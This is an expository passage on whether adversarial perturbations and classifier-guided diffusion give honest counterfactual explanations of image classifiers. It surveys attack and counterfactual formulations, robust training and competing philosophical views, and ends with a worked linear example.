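# Does adversarial-gradient guidance give honest counterfactual explanations of non-robust image classifiers?

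## Classifiers, adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "horse" or "zebra". A counterfactual explanation of one of its decisions is a changed version of the picture that gets a different label. If the classifier labels a photograph "horse", the counterfactual might show the same animal with black and white stripes, and a viewer would conclude that stripes affect this classifier's decision. Developers want such pictures for debugging. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier can predict well by using spurious features or artefacts of its dataset, and that an altered picture lets a developer check for this.

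However, the most direct way to compute such a change is also the standard way to fool a classifier. On a network trained in the ordinary way, it usually produces faint noise with no stripes. Researchers disagree about whether that noise, or a more natural-looking image made using it, shows what the classifier relies on.

### The classifier and its gradient

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier maps this list to a probability for each class. Its last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the number for class $y$ is $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given picture $x$. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy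 $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the correct label, averaged over the training pictures.

Training changes a classifier's weights, whereas attacks and counterfactuals hold the weights fixed and change the picture. Both use the input gradient, $\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x)$, a list of 150,528 slopes that give the effect of a tiny change in each pixel value on the score for class $y$. Of all tiny changes of the same Euclidean length, a change along this gradient raises the score the most. The gradient has the same shape as the picture, so it can be displayed as an image. It is accurate only near the current picture, so it must be recomputed after each step.

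### The attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Take a picture $x$ and any wrong label $l$, and find the smallest change $r$ for which the classifier gives $x+r$ the label $l$, with all pixel values still in range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l)$$

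and searched for a value of the constant $c$ at which the label flipped. The loss term pulls the picture toward the new label, and the other term penalises change. This worked on every picture they tried. They got a well-known ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs) to label a range of pictures "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel value.

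The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

The usual attack today is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. A targeted version, which aims at a chosen label $y'$, runs like this:

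1. Fix a budget, meaning a set $S$ of allowed changes. A common choice is that no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. Start at the original picture $x$ or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the loss toward the target, $L(x^t, y') = -\log p(y'\mid x^t)$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers this loss.
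4. If the result lies outside the budget, replace it with the nearest picture inside (the "projection").
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds or until the label flips.

In one line,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y')\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection and sgn keeps only the sign of each slope. When the budget is a Euclidean distance, implementations normally step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Mądry and colleagues wrote the untargeted version, with the true label and a plus sign, which drives the picture away from the correct answer. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test pictures, and the final losses came out tightly bunched. On that evidence they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

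### The counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations come from a different place. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. In their example a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. To find such a statement, they hold the weights fixed and solve

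$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's output, $y'$ the output one wants and $d$ a measure of distance. In practice one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. For $d$ they suggested adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that variable typically varies in the data, because this favours answers that alter only a few variables.

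Divide that objective by $\lambda$ and it becomes a loss toward the target plus a constant times a distance, which is the attack of Szegedy and colleagues with a squared error in place of the cross-entropy. Both are cases of

$$\min_{x'}\; L(x', y') + \lambda\, d(x, x').$$

PGD differs only in capping the distance instead of penalizing it. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, formulated counterfactuals and adversarial perturbations as the same problem of finding the nearest input with a different label, and called them formally equivalent.

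*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) also proves a narrow equivalence between Wachter's method and a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner. On a model whose score is linear, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, both methods move the input along $w$, and with matching settings they make the same change, $\frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$, where $s$ is the target score. But a deep network is at best roughly linear close to a given input, and the paper's experiments used tabular data, such as lending and criminal justice records. For photographs, the shared objective is therefore a stronger reason than this theorem to treat the two as one procedure.

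Counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks differ in what people expect of the result. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) defines a visual counterfactual as a minimal change that flips the label and is also perceptible and semantically meaningful. The objective above does not enforce those last two conditions. As *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) observes, the search for a counterfactual can therefore produce an adversarial attack instead, in which the picture gets the target label and stays close to the original, but a viewer sees no difference. Wachter and colleagues suspected that such pictures lie slightly outside the space of images that look like real data, usually called the data manifold. They thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers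 could characterise that space better.

### Standard and robust classifiers

One response to attacks is to train on them. Ordinary training produces what is called a standard classifier. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. Training alternates between the two, perturbing each batch with PGD and then updating the weights. The result is a robust classifier, whose predicted label mostly stays the same under small changes to the picture. But the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, kept only 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks.

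Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unmodified images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, with a full training set, this accuracy fell as the attack used in training grew stronger. A robust classifier is therefore a different model with its own weights and errors, and an explanation of it may not hold for the standard classifier that someone uses.

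Tsipras and colleagues found no coherent pattern in the raw input gradients of standard networks, while those of robust networks traced edges and other features a person would notice. The team then ran PGD with budgets far larger than in training, using a Euclidean distance of 40 on a subset of ImageNet, compared with 1 during training. The images made from standard networks looked like grainy copies of the originals, while those made from robust networks at the same distance showed traits of another class and could often pass for members of it.

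Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did the same with chosen targets and turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges, even though their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. For one set of demonstrations they allowed a distance of 300. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an all-black picture of that size is about 388 from an all-white one, so the limit barely restricted the changes, and these are not the small perturbations that make adversarial attacks alarming.

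A gradient is called perceptually aligned if following it adds recognisable traits of the target class to the image. Not every robust network has such gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports them in moderately robust networks but not in the least or most robust ones. Why they arise, and whether they represent the classifier more faithfully than noisy gradients do, are separate questions.

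### Diffusion models and classifier guidance

The other common way to get a recognisable picture is to bring in an image generator. Most recent work uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. Its training starts from a clean picture $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so the image gradually disappears. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly samples a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution, whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network's prediction and whose variance is $\Sigma_\theta$.

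One can also skip ahead. Putting the predicted noise into the mixing formula and solving for $x_0$ gives a one-step estimate of the clean image,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

This takes much less computation than running all the remaining steps, but it is only an approximation. *FiRe* (2026) warns that errors in the approximation can make the gradients of a classifier applied to it unstable.

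Left to itself, a diffusion model without class labels produces any sort of picture from its training distribution. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered one with a classifier. At each step they wanted a picture that was probable under the diffusion model and also probable to get label $y$, so they multiplied the two probabilities. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic curve. Near $\mu_\theta$ they approximated the classifier's log-probability by a straight line, and adding a straight line to a quadratic curve shifts its peak without changing its width. The result is the old Gaussian with a new mean:

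$$\mu_\theta(x_t,t) + s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t,t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

In classifier guidance, the derivation gives $s=1$, but a user can set $s$ higher. The added term is the same gradient that a targeted attack follows, and *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that guided sampling can be read as an adversarial attack on the classifier. *Generative Models* (2026) calls the term the "adversarial gradient".

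Dhariwal and Nichol found that at a guidance scale of $s=1$, their classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50% for the intended class, yet the pictures did not look like that class. At $s=10$, pictures generated for the corgi class looked like corgis, and they reported that the larger scale did not yield adversarial examples. But they had trained their classifier on pictures at every level of noise, and the classifiers people want explained normally have no such training.

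Augustin and colleagues therefore give the classifier the one-step estimate $\hat x_0$ in place of the noisy picture, and they add a distance term to keep the result near the original $x$. Their basic formula for the mean is

$$\mu_\theta + \Sigma_\theta\,\nabla_{x_t}\big[\,C_c\log p(y'\mid \hat x_0) - C_d\, d(x,\hat x_0)\,\big],$$

where $C_c$ and $C_d$ set the strength of the two pulls. The bracket is the counterfactual objective again with its sign reversed, now spread over many denoising steps. Adversarial-gradient guidance is the general name for steering a visual counterfactual by the gradient of the classifier under study, with or without a diffusion model. Any other model that takes part, whether a generator, a robust classifier or a smoothed copy of the original, is a helper model.

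### What makes a counterfactual honest

Explanations can seldom be checked against a known right answer, and *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) adds that what makes an explanation good depends on its use. The use here is to find out what a classifier relies on, so a counterfactual counts as honest if the classifier being explained responds to the visible change, relies on the same feature in real images, and no helper model supplied the change. Each of these three conditions needs its own evidence.

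Anyone with access to the classifier can check whether a change flips its label by running it on the altered picture. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) measures this by the flip rate, the share of counterfactuals that get the target label. The test has to use the finished picture and the original classifier, because a change that flips the label of a robust or smoothed stand-in may not flip the original's. Plain adversarial perturbations usually pass this test easily.

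When a counterfactual flips the classifier's decision, it shows only that the change was enough for that image. It doesn't show that the classifier relies on the changed feature for real images. For example, painting stripes on a horse might change the label to "zebra" even if the classifier mostly recognises real zebras by the grassland behind them. Santurkar and colleagues saw something similar in one of their robust horse-and-zebra classifiers, which appeared to associate horses with blue sky. Finding out whether a classifier relies on a feature takes evidence from outside the counterfactual, such as its behaviour on real images without the feature, or a misleading cue that the experimenter planted in the training data.

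A feature's absence from a counterfactual also proves little. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades, and its counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students. Someone who saw only the explanations for white students could have wrongly concluded that the network did not use race.

Some changes in a counterfactual may come from the generative model used to produce it rather than from the classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues give the example of an edit meant to change a smile, where the denoising process may also change the person's hairstyle. The classifier's gradient may have played no part in the new hairstyle. A flip rate cannot detect this, because the label flips even if only a small part of the change affects the classifier and the generator added the rest. Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model trained without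 class labels so that it would not add class information of its own.

Legibility is a fourth property, separate from honesty. A change is legible if a person can recognise and name it. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) makes a related distinction between plausible counterfactuals, which fit the data, and faithful ones, which fit what the model has learned about the data. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise prioritises faithfulness to the model's decision process over plausibility. Stripes that a generator adds to a horse are legible even if the classifier does not use stripes. A faint texture that the classifier uses on thousands of real photographs can be an honest change even if no one who sees it could name it.

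## The view that an adversarial perturbation is already an honest explanation

If a faint texture can be an honest change, an ordinary attack may already produce honest explanations. On this view, the explanation is the difference between the attacked image and the original. This difference changes the classifier's output by construction, and it comes from that classifier's gradient alone, so no generator or second classifier can have added anything. If it looks like noise, then the classifier is sensitive to patterns that look like noise, which its developers should perhaps know.

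### The closest world in which the label differs

Wachter and colleagues based their comparison on DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips a label. They argued that, with the right distance function, this is the same as finding the closest possible world in which the classifier decides differently. Their explanations have the form "if q were false, S would not believe p". This describes only what S believes, so the change doesn't have to make sense to anyone. Someone might trust a person for being a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. By the same standard, a texture that no human would use can explain a classifier's label.

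Their reservation was about the distance function. They wrote that standard attacks tend to make small changes to many variables, whereas a person would understand a larger change to a few. Their law-school example shows how much the choice of distance function affects the explanation. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48, and they looked for the closest values that would bring the network's prediction down to the average. Using a plain squared Euclidean distance, they got a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. When they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, they got 3.5 and 33.1 for the same student and network.

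If the score is roughly linear, the smallest change in Euclidean distance alters every pixel value in proportion to the score's slope for that value. If the limit is instead on the largest change to any pixel value, as in the common form of PGD, the best attack moves all of them by the same amount. If the distance is the sum of absolute changes, the smallest change goes entirely into the pixel value with the steepest slope, until that value reaches the end of its range. So whoever picks the distance function decides whether the classifier's gradient produces a haze over the whole picture or a few bright dots.

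### When attacks and counterfactuals coincide

The match that Pawelczyk and colleagues proved between Wachter's method and Carlini and Wagner's attack, for a linear score $f(x)$ with gradient $w$, extends to DeepFool. Put the boundary between the classes at a score of zero, and let $s$ be Wachter's target score, $\lambda$ the weight on the squared Euclidean distance and $c$ the weight on the loss in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The changes are then

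$$\delta_{\text{Wachter}}=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,\qquad \delta_{\text{CW}}=c\,w,\qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}}=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The two perturbations differ only in length. If the target is the boundary itself ($s=0$) and $c=-f(x)/\lVert w\rVert^2$, they coincide as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Any positive $\lambda$ leaves the counterfactual slightly short of its target. The paper gives a finite value for an exact match, $\lambda=\lVert w\rVert^2/(\lVert w\rVert^2-1)$, but its appendix drops a factor of $1/\lambda$ in the derivation.

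For other settings they proved an upper limit on the distance between the two results:

$$\lVert x_{\text{Wachter}}-x_{\text{CW}}\rVert_p\;\le\;\left\lVert \frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda}\Big(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\Big)-c\,I\right\rVert_p\lVert w\rVert_p .$$

The limit for DeepFool has the same form, with $-f(x)/\lVert w\rVert^2$ in place of $c$. The last factor makes the bound loose wherever the gradient is steep.

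They also compared two methods that search inside a generative model, a counterfactual method called C-CHVAE and an attack called NAE. The two have the same objective if they share a generator and the user holds no features fixed. The bound here is $L(r_1+r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances each search travelled inside the generator and $L$ limits how fast the generator's output can change. This result is weak because it follows from both searches starting at the same point.

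The bounds held in experiments on three tables of personal data: the Adult census data (48,842 people, labeled by whether their income was above or below $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). On small neural networks, Wachter's method and the two gradient attacks changed the columns by amounts that ranked in almost the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 on Adult and COMPAS. Correlations between a gradient method and a generator-based one were lower, at 0.63 to 0.74.

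These networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units, so the linear approximation may suit them far better than it suits an image classifier. Table columns also have names, so a reader knows what changed when a counterfactual alters "hours worked per week". A change to 150,528 pixel values can match an attack just as closely without the reader being able to interpret it.

The broader link between explanations and adversarial examples does not depend on a linear score. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features that can flip the prediction when only those features change, within a fixed distance of the input. If such a set exists, so does an adversarial example that changes only those features. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses this overlap in practice. It generates counterfactuals while training a model and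 reuses those within a small distance of the original input as adversarial examples, so adversarial training adds almost no computation.

The equivalence, though, might mean either that attacks are explanations or that some popular explanations are only attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues leaned toward the second reading and asked whether anyone really wants counterfactuals to resemble adversarial examples.

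### Leaving out the second model

The better argument for raw perturbations is that the change comes from the classifier alone. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* contrasts counterfactuals with methods such as LIME, which fit a simple substitute model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. A counterfactual avoids the risk that the substitute misrepresents the classifier, because the classifier itself assigns the new label. But when a generator helps to make the counterfactual, the generator rather than the classifier determines what a realistic change looks like.

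Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, make the same complaint about medical imaging, where generative methods explain one black box with another. Their alternative isn't a gradient attack, but it also does without a generator:

1. Take a scan that the classifier labels healthy, and find the most similar scan that it labels diseased.
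2. Find a smallest set of pixels in the diseased scan that is enough for that label when a mask covers everything else.
3. In a small rectangle of the healthy scan, move the pixel values step by step toward the values in that set, until the label flips.
4. If it doesn't flip, try a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues tried the method on two existing classifiers without retraining them, using 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions. It changed the predictions, and the edited images stayed closer to the originals than those made by generative methods. A small edit that looks nothing like disease may flip the label to "diseased". Kelly and colleagues count that as a success, because the purpose of an audit is to expose such a mismatch. A defender of raw perturbations can argue that noise that flips the label is a success for the same reason.

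However, leaving out the generator does not necessarily make a counterfactual more faithful. *Faithful Model Explanations* also measured how far counterfactuals lie from samples of what the classifier itself has learned about the target class, so lower scores are better. It drew those samples by following the classifier's gradient from random starting points and adding noise at each step. On a simple digit classifier, Wachter's method, which uses no generator, scored 0.247, and REVISE, which searches inside one, scored 0.248. On an ensemble of networks for housing data, REVISE did slightly better, with 3.96 against 4.04. Wachter's method therefore has no clear advantage on this measure, though the samples may be a poor guide for a classifier that was not trained to generate data.

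### Is the noise a fact about the classifier?

Two experiments support the claim that noisy perturbations follow patterns the network really uses. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, used DeepFool to push pictures up to the boundary of a class. They measured how the boundary curved there, averaged over many pictures, and kept the directions with the strongest curvature. Adding enough of one such direction moved almost any picture into the class. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified a deer as a frog after mild diamond-shaped stripes were added to the picture. Viewed as images, these directions were simple patterns with no visible connection to the class. Yet the networks relied on the same directions for their accuracy, so suppressing the response to them also reduced accuracy. The diamond pattern is therefore part of what that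 network uses to identify frogs.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the connection by changing the training data. They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the two classes. For the trained network, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that dimension and 12.4 when the perturbation could use only the other 99. The smallest perturbation therefore pointed to the informative feature.

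With photographs, nobody knows in advance which features are informative. The team split images into bands, from coarse patterns to fine detail, and measured the smallest perturbation within each band that flipped the label. On ImageNet, these perturbations could be much smaller in the coarse bands than in the fine ones. When the team swapped coarse and fine patterns in all the training pictures and trained new networks, the sizes largely swapped too. The sizes therefore depended on the data and not just on the network's design.

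The most useful result came from CIFAR-10, where small perturbations worked in every band, including fine detail. When the team removed fine detail from the training pictures, the resulting network no longer responded to fine perturbations, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only about 3 percentage points. But a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labelled only 27.45% of pictures correctly once their fine detail was removed. This evidence from real photographs suggests that the ordinary network depended on detail that people barely notice, though part of the drop may have come from the pictures being unlike anything in its training. The method also shows only which bands matter, not whether the particular pattern in one perturbation does. Even for bands, it needs a suitable way of dividing up the image, since the differences disappeared when the directions were chosen randomly.

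So the noise does contain information about the classifier. The stronger claim, that a noisy perturbation proves the classifier relies on noise, is harder to defend. *Faithful Model Explanations* gives a small example in which three methods each altered a handwritten nine so that the same classifier labelled it a seven. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original, one looked like a typical adversarial example, and the one made with a generator looked much more like a real seven. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a seven.

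The gradient of an ordinary network can produce recognisable pictures without a generator. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) worked with CLIP models, which score how well a picture matches a text and are not trained to make pictures. Adjusting pixels directly to match a text gave the usual noise. They then wrote the picture as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame up to the full 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers at once while randomly shifting the picture and adding pixel noise. This produced recognisable volcanoes and winter streets. Part of the noisy look therefore comes from the search method. This partly supports the view, since legible changes may be possible without a helper model. But the layered search favours natural-looking pictures, and that preference came from Fort and Whitaker, not from CLIP.

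### The perceptual ball

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, by Elliott, Law and Wachter's co-author Russell (2019), is the most direct attempt to turn attacks on an unmodified classifier into explanations. They asked why the smallest edit that stops a classifier from seeing a bird doesn't mainly alter the bird, and they blamed exploding gradients. A deep network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so in some directions a tiny change can grow exponentially from layer to layer. An attack finds these directions because a small edit along them can change the classifier's output.

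Their remedy was to make such growth expensive. Let $M(x')$ be the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label, so that the label has changed once $M$ is negative. They chose a negative target $T$ and minimised

$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2+\lambda'\sum_{l}\big\lVert C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 ,$$

where $C^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of the network's inner layer $l$. Without the middle term this is a standard attack. The middle term, known as a perceptual loss, penalises any change that strongly disturbs the inner layers, so the search has to flip the label while leaving them mostly as they were. All these layers belong to the classifier under study, so there is still no helper model. As the penalty covered more and higher layers, the perturbation became more compact and settled on the object.

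The perturbation was still invisible to the eye, so Elliott and colleagues turned it into a heat map by averaging the squared change at each pixel over the colour channels and blurring the result. They scored the maps on the first 2,000 validation images of ImageNet with a standard network, VGG19. They kept the brightest part of each map, drew a box around its largest connected region, and counted a success if the overlap between this box and the true box around the object was at least half of their combined area. They used the brightness threshold that worked best for each method.

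| Method | Share of objects missed |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (a common heat-map method) | 48% |
| Best earlier methods | 44% |
| Attack without the inner-layer penalty | 46% |
| Attack with the penalty | 43% |
| Attack with the penalty, multiplied by the gradient | 41% |

The plain attack already did better than Grad-CAM, which supports the original view. The gain from the penalty is modest, and the team chose which layers to penalise using 1,000 of the same images.

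Localisation is also an odd test of honesty, because a map scores well by covering the object that a person would point to. If a classifier recognised zebras by the grassland behind them, an honest map would highlight the grass and fail. The paper's failure cases include maps that highlighted children near a tricycle and people in front of a mountain. These may be errors of the method, or the maps may correctly show what the classifier used, and the box score doesn't distinguish between the two.

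In another test, they turned pixels grey, starting with those the map marked as most important, and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. On this measure, where lower is better, the penalised attack scored 0.07, the plain attack 0.10 and the best earlier method 0.09. The maps also degraded when the team replaced the network's weights with random ones, so the maps depend on what the network learned.

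Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, limited an adversarial attack by a measure of visual quality and found that the changes fell in regions that class activation maps, another kind of heat map, marked as important. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) starts from an adversarial example and adds up gradients along the path back to the original picture to score each pixel's contribution. Both methods, like the perceptual ball, produce a map of where the classifier is sensitive. Such a map can mark a horse's flank without showing whether stripes, colour or some invisible texture would change the label there.

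### From flipping a label to deciding one

The perceptual ball also poses a problem for the view it came from. Elliott and colleagues penalised changes in the inner layers because they thought the smallest perturbations "break the classifier" by exploiting its instability. If they are right, part of a raw perturbation works only because small changes grow as they pass through the network, and the same pattern may play no role when the network labels an ordinary photograph.

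For existing images, Kelly and colleagues call a set of pixels a complete explanation of a label if those pixels are enough on their own to produce the label and removing them from the picture changes the label. An adversarial perturbation, like any counterfactual, meets only the weaker condition of being enough to produce the label in one particular picture. The attack doesn't check whether real images of the target class contain the pattern, or whether they would lose their label without it.

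Defenders of the view therefore need evidence from real images. The CIFAR-10 result provides some evidence for fine detail as a whole, and a well-known experiment in which a new model learned from perturbations to classify real photographs provides more. Defenders still have to show that the pattern in a given perturbation, and not just the label flip it causes, reveals what determines the labels of real images.

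## The view that a perturbation is true of the model but explains nothing

Other researchers accept that a perturbation correctly shows how a classifier responds to a small change, but deny that this explains its decisions. According to *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* (2022), it is hard to learn much about a network from pixel-level attacks beyond the fact that such attacks are possible. The paper contrasts these attacks with the ringlet butterfly, whose wing spots predators mistake for eyes. Anyone can describe that trick, and we can learn something from the description about how the predators see.

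### Equal procedures, unequal explanations

Browne and Swift present it as a paradox that searching for the nearest input with a different label gives a useful explanation of a refused loan but baffling noise for a photograph. They call this gap the "explanatory divide" and reject both of the reasons that Wachter and colleagues offered for it.

One proposed reason why adversarial perturbations explain nothing is that attacks use the wrong distance function and spread the change over too many variables. Browne and Swift agree that a short list of changes is easier to understand. But they point to an attack that alters a single pixel, which in most cases is enough to change a network's label. A person can see the altered pixel and still learn nothing about why the label changed.

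The second reason was that adversarial images are not possible worlds, because they lie outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reply that edited images are common, and that adversarial images can still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. An attacker may also plant one deliberately. This reply is weaker than the first because it shows that perturbed images can exist, but not that they resemble the images a classifier normally receives.

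Browne and Swift's own answer is that the variables on a loan form mean something to the applicant and pixel values do not. A counterfactual about income is easy to understand. One about race is also an explanation, even if it mainly gives a reason to disregard the decision. The redness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and the things a person would mention, such as a wheel or a window, span many pixels in a pattern that differs between photographs. The optimisation treats both kinds of input as lists of numbers, so Browne and Swift conclude that no improvement to the computation can supply the missing meaning.

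They suggest looking for it inside the network. In their invented example, the network labels a picture "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. At 0.87, the label would have been "car". Such an explanation requires neurons whose activity reliably matches a human concept. When they wrote, researchers had found a neuron that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no visible pattern. Combinations of neurons may be just as meaningful as single ones, which makes the search practically endless.

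Even a complete dictionary of neurons would not solve the problem. A search over named neurons could change thousands of them slightly, as an attack does with pixels, and arrive at a combination that no photograph produces. The names would make the change easier to read, but they would not show that the classifier relies on it for real images.

### Misclassification

An attack can also use a variable whose meaning is clear. In an example from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), a loan applicant claims two more pets than she has, and the bank's system approves her. Freiesleben also notes that researchers have designed attacks for tabular data, and that others have made apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without first decoding the network's hidden concepts. He therefore rejects the idea that the meaning of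 the inputs distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, and proposes two other criteria.

For a classifier $f$, an original input $x$ and a distance $d$, his definitions amount to this:

- A counterfactual is an input $c$ with $f(c)\neq f(x)$ that is as close to $x$ as any such input can be.
- An adversarial input $a$ also has $f(a)\neq f(x)$, but it only has to lie within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $f(a)$ must differ from the true label of $a$.

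His main argument for the second definition is a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. This classifier would still have counterfactuals. A search starting from a handwritten 3 would find a similar-looking 9, which the classifier would correctly label a 9. But it would have no adversarial inputs, because it never makes mistakes, so the two concepts must differ.

According to Freiesleben, the search so often finds errors when the input is a photograph because the training pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and pictures of different classes lie far apart in that space. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably one for which the classifier has had no relevant training. Loan data have fewer variables with simpler dependencies, so the search more often finds a case that the model handles correctly.

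He considers closeness the less important criterion. An attacker can accept a perturbation that is somewhat larger than necessary, but an explanation that isn't as close as possible may include irrelevant changes. Suppose the nearest successful application has a higher income, and a slightly more distant one has the same higher income and a different gender. If the system ignores gender, the second application will wrongly suggest that gender mattered.

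These definitions separate the two concepts, but they do not show that a perturbation explains nothing. Whether a perturbed picture is misclassified depends on its correct label, which is not a fact about how the classifier works. For example, a classifier that recognises zebras by the grassland behind them may label a horse photograph "zebra" when only the background is changed. The new picture is misclassified, and with a large enough $\varepsilon$ it is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, yet a developer would want to see it. Freiesleben accepts such cases and says that misclassified counterfactuals are useful for finding bugs and contesting decisions.

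He also concedes that he has no formal account of misclassification that works without true labels, which are expensive and sometimes unavailable. He suggests defining an adversarial input as a small change to causally irrelevant features that changes the label the model assigns, but he is unsure whether causal models are the right language for pixels.

### A worked example

Neither account considers how the perturbed features vary in real images. A small linear classifier shows why this matters. It has one input that measures shape, with a weight of 1, and 10,000 inputs that measure tiny details of texture, each with a weight of 0.05. To change the label of a certain picture, the score has to move by 5. The smallest change in Euclidean distance is

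$$\delta=\frac{5}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,\qquad \lVert w\rVert^2 = 1^2 + 10{,}000\times 0.05^2 = 26 .$$

The perturbation moves shape by $5/26$, or about 0.19, and each texture input by about 0.0096. Shape contributes 0.19 to the change in the score and texture contributes 4.81, or 96% of the total. Someone who looked only at this perturbation would conclude that the classifier mostly detects texture.

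Now suppose that shape varies across real images with a standard deviation of 5, and that each texture input varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance of the score is

$$1^2\times 5^2 \;+\; 10{,}000\times 0.05^2\times 0.01^2 \;=\; 25 + 0.0025 .$$

Shape accounts for over 99.9% of the variance in the classifier's score. If the inputs are normally distributed and the boundary lies at the average score, replacing every texture value with its average would change the label of about 0.3% of pictures, while replacing shape with its average would change about half.

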